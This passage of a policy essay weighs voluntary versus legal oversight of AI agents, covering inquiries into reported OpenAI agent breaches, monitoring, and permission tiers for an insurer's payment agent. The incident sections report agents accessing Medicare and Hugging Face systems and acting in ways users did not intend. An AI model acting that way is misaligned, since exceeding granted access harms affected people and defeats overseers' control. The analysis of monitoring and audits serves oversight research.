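Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that they take effect faster than laws. METR's staff were inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's essay, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, if Congress passed it. The EU has already had to postpone its rules on human oversight. But measures adopted quickly can also be incomplete. OpenAI's assessors, for example, received less access than its chief executive had promised.

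Companies also know their systems better than legislators do. Developers and evaluators are still working out how to run an embedded assessment, so a law that prescribed one method now could make a poor one compulsory. But companies with this expertise still have a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. One answer is to let developers' experts help write the rules while somebody else decides whether a company has followed them. INPO's inspectors came from the industry, but the government had the power to close a plant.

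Voluntary policies are easy to adapt when a new model has unforeseen abilities, but the same flexibility allowed Anthropic to remove its pause pledge. Anthropic's defenders could reply that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. That defence is reasonable, but it also supports a rule that binds everyone. Amodei seems to agree, since he now wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps.

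Selective disclosure is harder to justify. A company that chooses its evaluators, the staff they may interview and the passages they must remove can influence the findings without rewriting them. Giving evaluators the right to object publicly to redactions reduces this problem, because readers at least learn that something is missing, but it does not help with evidence the evaluators never saw.

The accord's six signatories include the developers of several of the most capable models, but not DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, whose models companies can download and run themselves. Gray Swan found that such openly available models were generally easier to manipulate. An insurer that builds its claims agent on one of them gets no protection from the accord and has not promised anyone that a person will check the payments. It could publish such a promise, along with the share of planted errors its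 handlers catch, and customers could then hold it to account.

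## How assessments are used in policy and in organisations

It is often hard to tell whether research on AI agents changed what lawmakers and managers decided. The best evidence is a document, such as a law that names a study or a company's record of a change it made after a finding. A claim that a report "informed" a decision is much weaker evidence, because people might have decided the same thing without the report.

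### From a study to a law

California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, draws on the work of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which its opening findings mention. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked this group of experts for advice. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 has provisions on all three.

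The report's influence on the bill is clearest in the transparency duties, because the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added them in July 2025, a few weeks after the group published its final report. The bill already protected whistleblowers before the report came out.

A citation can also have legal effects. Texas names NIST's framework in the defence it offers companies, so a court may have to decide whether a company followed the framework.

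The AI Agent Index includes advice for policymakers, but giving advice doesn't show that anyone took it.

### International reports and negotiations

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments agreed to support what became the *International AI Safety Report*. There is less evidence that the report has influenced diplomacy in turn. In February 2026, the law firm Covington predicted on its blog, Inside Privacy, that the new edition's findings "will inform discussions" at that month's AI summit in India, but it cited no negotiating text that the report had changed. Delegates may well have read the report, but showing that it influenced them would require a summit document that relies on one of its findings, or a record of a government changing its position because of it.

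Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy ozone. Article 6 of the treaty requires them to use expert assessments to review its limits at least every four years. The first assessment, in 1989, found that the agreed cuts would not stop the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the countries decided to phase out CFCs almost entirely by 2000.

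No treaty gives the *International AI Safety Report* a comparable role. The ozone negotiators also had the advantage that scientists could measure how much ozone was left, while nobody has an equally good measure of how well people supervise agents.

### Incidents that lead to inquiries

Incidents have prompted official responses faster than studies have. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a "rapid review" by Australian agencies. The 6 October hearing was part of a wider parliamentary inquiry into AI.

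Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light if the company had not emailed Services Australia. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend. A government that relies on voluntary reports therefore depends on the developer to look for such incidents and report them. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

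Much would depend on when the deadline starts. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of OpenAI documenting the Medicare access, the government would have known by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the access.

The recipient also has to be ready to pass the news on. After OpenAI's email arrived, it took nine days for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials.

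In September, US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Solender and Curi (2026) first reported the inquiry in *Scoop*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said the company was reckless to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate requests for information from senators of both parties.

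Chris Painter, METR's president, told a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September that agents often work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He also called for more public information about incidents and safeguards. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported this call, but that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

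Hawley prefers legal liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his plan to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly. User liability could affect an insurer far more than a safety law for large developers would. If an insurer let an agent make payments without any checks, a court might have to decide whether that was reckless.

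The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which are legal demands for information. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *Scoop* on 15 October, and the agency confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and a source said the agency also plans to question the companies' top executives.

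Marketing claims matter because the FTC can act against deceptive ones without a special law on AI. If a company advertises that its agent always asks before making a purchase, and the agent does not, the advertisement could become evidence against the company.

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, first investigated the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its security incidents. He sued the company in November.

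| Inquiry | Origin | Results so far | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government and parliament | The Medicare breach, though the parliamentary inquiry covers AI in general | A taskforce, a review, a public apology and almost 100 pages of correspondence | AI safety legislation expected in 2027 |
| US Senate subcommittee | The Hugging Face breach | 16 questions and a hearing | No public answers or report known |
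| FTC | Began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios | Subpoenas to two companies | No public findings or charges known |
| California attorney general | The Hugging Face breach | A subpoena and a lawsuit | Lawsuit pending |

Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling* notes that Democrats take over the Senate in January, so Hawley, who leads the inquiry, should lose his chairmanship. His successor could drop it, but two Democrats at the hearing, Andy Kim and Richard Blumenthal, also criticised voluntary measures.

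### A finding that changes a company's controls

OpenAI says it changed its monitoring after it found the Australian breaches. Kwon told the October hearing that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the new monitoring let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

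That would be a large improvement on the Medicare case, in which OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the access. The two times are comparable only if the 48 hours began when OpenAI learned of the hack, and KBC doesn't specify when they began. The evidence also comes from Kwon's own testimony. An outside evaluator could test the new system by triggering the alarm and timing the response.

Looking for old failures is expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. An insurer has far fewer records, but it too would spend less to find a fault if it looked soon after the agent acted.

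### Do the authors' conclusions follow from their evidence?

Staufer and colleagues conclude from the AI Agent Index that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". Their data support the first claim if sufficient reporting means that buyers and regulators can find basic safety information in public, since the researchers found none for more than half of the safety entries. Some of that information may exist in private or in a language the researchers did not search, but it does not help buyers who cannot see it.

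The case for legal requirements is less direct, so it seems right to state it tentatively. Staufer and colleagues also mention large, coordinated industry efforts as a way to improve documentation, and a survey of documents at one date can't show which approach would work better. It also can't show that disclosure makes agents safer, because a company could publish a complete report on an agent that nobody supervises.

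Any reporting requirement would have to specify who reports what. A platform company could describe its approval settings, but only an insurer using the platform would know which of them it has turned off. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model could give regulators and buyers false assurance about the agent built on it.

Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that it is too early to mandate particular forms of oversight. It says a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends that regulators instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

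The data support the point about friction. Anthropic's sample contained almost a million tool calls, and few companies would use an agent that needed a click to approve each one. The point about safety goes further than the evidence. Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually, but it did not measure how many errors got through under either method, so the finding doesn't show that approving fewer actions is as safe.

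Approval of every action is also an extreme example, and neither the EU AI Act nor the main US state laws require it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. A rule limited to those calls would have required approval for about one call in 125, so the study could equally support an argument for a narrow mandate.

Most of the evidence on experienced users comes from programming, where agents' work is unusually easy to check. In fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects that users may change their habits more slowly or differently. This is a good reason not to base rules for medicine or finance on evidence from Claude Code.

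Anthropic's advice that developers should monitor agents after release follows more directly from its study, because tests before release could not have shown how often customers interrupt an agent. But Anthropic sees only fragments of its customers' sessions, so customers would have to do part of this monitoring.

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people unprotected. Evidence alone can't settle such questions, as one of the report's findings shows. According to Inside Privacy, clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. A hospital might respond by having doctors regularly work without the AI, or it might decide that the tumours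 the AI finds are worth the loss of skill. The choice depends on how many tumours the AI finds and how much the hospital values doctors who can manage without it.

The report's restraint fits the limited evidence on whether safeguards work, but its authors still influence policy by choosing which risks and studies to include.

The Index's conclusion and Anthropic's are compatible. A law could require companies to publish how many planted errors their overseers catch, while letting the companies choose their method of oversight. This would provide information that is now missing without requiring people to approve agents' actions one by one.

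### Controls inside an organisation

An organisation that wants to act on this evidence can start by listing its agents. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses and update it every year. An insurer's entry for an agent that pays suppliers could list its purpose, its model, the systems it can reach, its passwords and the date of its last test. When the insurer retires the agent, it can use the entry to find which passwords to cancel.

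Each agent also needs a named owner. The memorandum required every agency to have a chief AI officer, but one senior official can't follow the daily work of hundreds of agents. For the payment agent, the owner might be the head of accounts payable, who knows the suppliers and can change how the agent works. If the company named a junior employee without that authority, the employee could be blamed for the agent's mistakes but couldn't correct them.

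The owner can then sort the agent's possible actions into permission tiers. The table shows how the insurer might do this, following the advice in Singapore's framework for agentic AI.

| The agent's action | Permission | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and match it to an order | Allowed | None beyond the log |
| Pay a known supplier up to $10,000 | Allowed | Staff check a random 5% afterwards |
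| Pay more than $10,000, or make any payment the bank could not recall | Only with approval | A person compares the invoice, order and delivery record beforehand |
| Change a supplier's bank details or its own payment limit | Blocked | A person makes the change without the agent |

The limit should apply to the total paid to each supplier in a day. Otherwise the agent could pay $27,000 in three payments of $9,000 without asking anyone.

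Anyone who checks the agent's payments should be able to pause it without first asking a manager. A needless pause delays some payments to suppliers by a day, but the agent may repeat an error fifty more times while an employee waits for permission. Restarting the agent can require the owner's consent, because someone should first confirm that the fault is gone.

The board needs enough information to decide how much risk the company will accept. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects the boards of certain banks to approve a policy on model risk and to appoint an accountable person. The insurer's board could apply the same idea to agents and receive a quarterly report on money lost, errors caught, pauses and overdue tests, since it would learn very little from the number of agents in use alone.

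Some controls depend on the supplier. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, gives the example of an agent that mistakenly buys something from an airline. The deployer could have required approval, the user could have refused to let the agent buy things, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each could have prevented the mistake, so each can blame the others.

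A contract can settle part of this in advance. Besides a complete log and a way to stop a single agent, the insurer could ask its supplier for notice before the model changes and a report within 24 hours of any security incident. It should also negotiate who pays for which errors. If the supplier refuses to provide the log or a way to stop the agent, the insurer should give the agent less access.

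Insurance can cover some of the remaining losses. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude certain harm involving generative AI from general liability policies, so a company has to check whether its policy covers an agent's mistakes. Insurance also pays only after the damage, and it can't restore a customer's lost medical privacy.

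### Checking a sample of invoices

Suppose the agent pays 1,000 invoices a day, ten of them wrongly, and staff check a random 5% afterwards. Each wrong invoice has a 95% chance of not being checked, so the chance that staff miss all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. Over five days, with 50 wrong invoices, that chance rises to about 92%.

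The check therefore works well for discovering that something is wrong, but it prevents few losses. On average, staff find one wrong invoice every two days, and in that time the agent pays 20 wrong invoices. To have a 95% chance of finding an error on the first day, staff would have to check about 26% of all invoices, and they would still miss roughly three-quarters of the wrong ones.

These figures also assume that staff recognise every error they see. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants fixed only 39% of silent defects. If staff recognised errors at that rate, the chance of finding an error would fall to about 18% on the first day and 63% within five days.

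Approving large payments beforehand protects much more money for the same effort. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 invoices are for $30,000 each and the others average $400. The 20 large ones are 2% of the invoices but about 60% of the money. At ten minutes each, one employee could check them all in three hours and 20 minutes. She may still miss an error, but she sees each large payment before the money leaves and has time to compare it with the order.

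The insurer should also decide in advance how many errors justify a pause. If it expects one wrong invoice a day, it could pause the agent whenever staff find two wrong invoices within five days. If the agent produced ten a day, this rule would pause it within the first five days about 72% of the time. At the expected rate, the rule would cause a needless pause in only about 2% of five-day periods.

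The other controls determine what happens after the pause. Suppose both errors are duplicate payments. The owner searches the log for other payments with the same supplier and amount, and finds that the duplicates began on the day the agent's vendor changed its model. She asks for the money back, adds duplicate invoices to the tests for every new model, and reports the loss to the board. Without the log, she would have to search 5,000 invoices by hand. She might never learn the cause if the contract didn't require notice of model changes.

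### When a measure becomes a target

Once managers reward people for improving a number, the number may stop measuring what the managers care about. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. The share of an AI agent's actions with a human in the loop is especially vulnerable to it.

Suppose an agent reads 900 files and makes 100 payments a day, and the company sets a target of human involvement in 90% of these actions. The easiest way to meet the target is to have an employee click "approve" for every file the agent reads and let all 100 payments go through unchecked. If she carefully reviewed every payment instead and ignored the file reading, the company would score 10%, even though its money would be much safer.

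The score can also rise without any more supervision. Some of the labels behind Anthropic's 73% figure, for example, recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic had no target to meet and disclosed the problem, but a company would have less reason to disclose it if bonuses or meeting a regulator's threshold depended on the score.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a better measure, because they can't improve it by clicking faster. But a team that designs its own test could plant errors that are easy to spot, and reviewers may learn what the planted errors look like. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors and change them regularly, using real mistakes from the company's records.

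A manager can lower incident counts by discouraging reports. An insurer could instead compare the errors its staff report with those an independent reviewer finds in the same invoices. If the reviewer finds many that nobody reported, a low incident count is a sign of underreporting.
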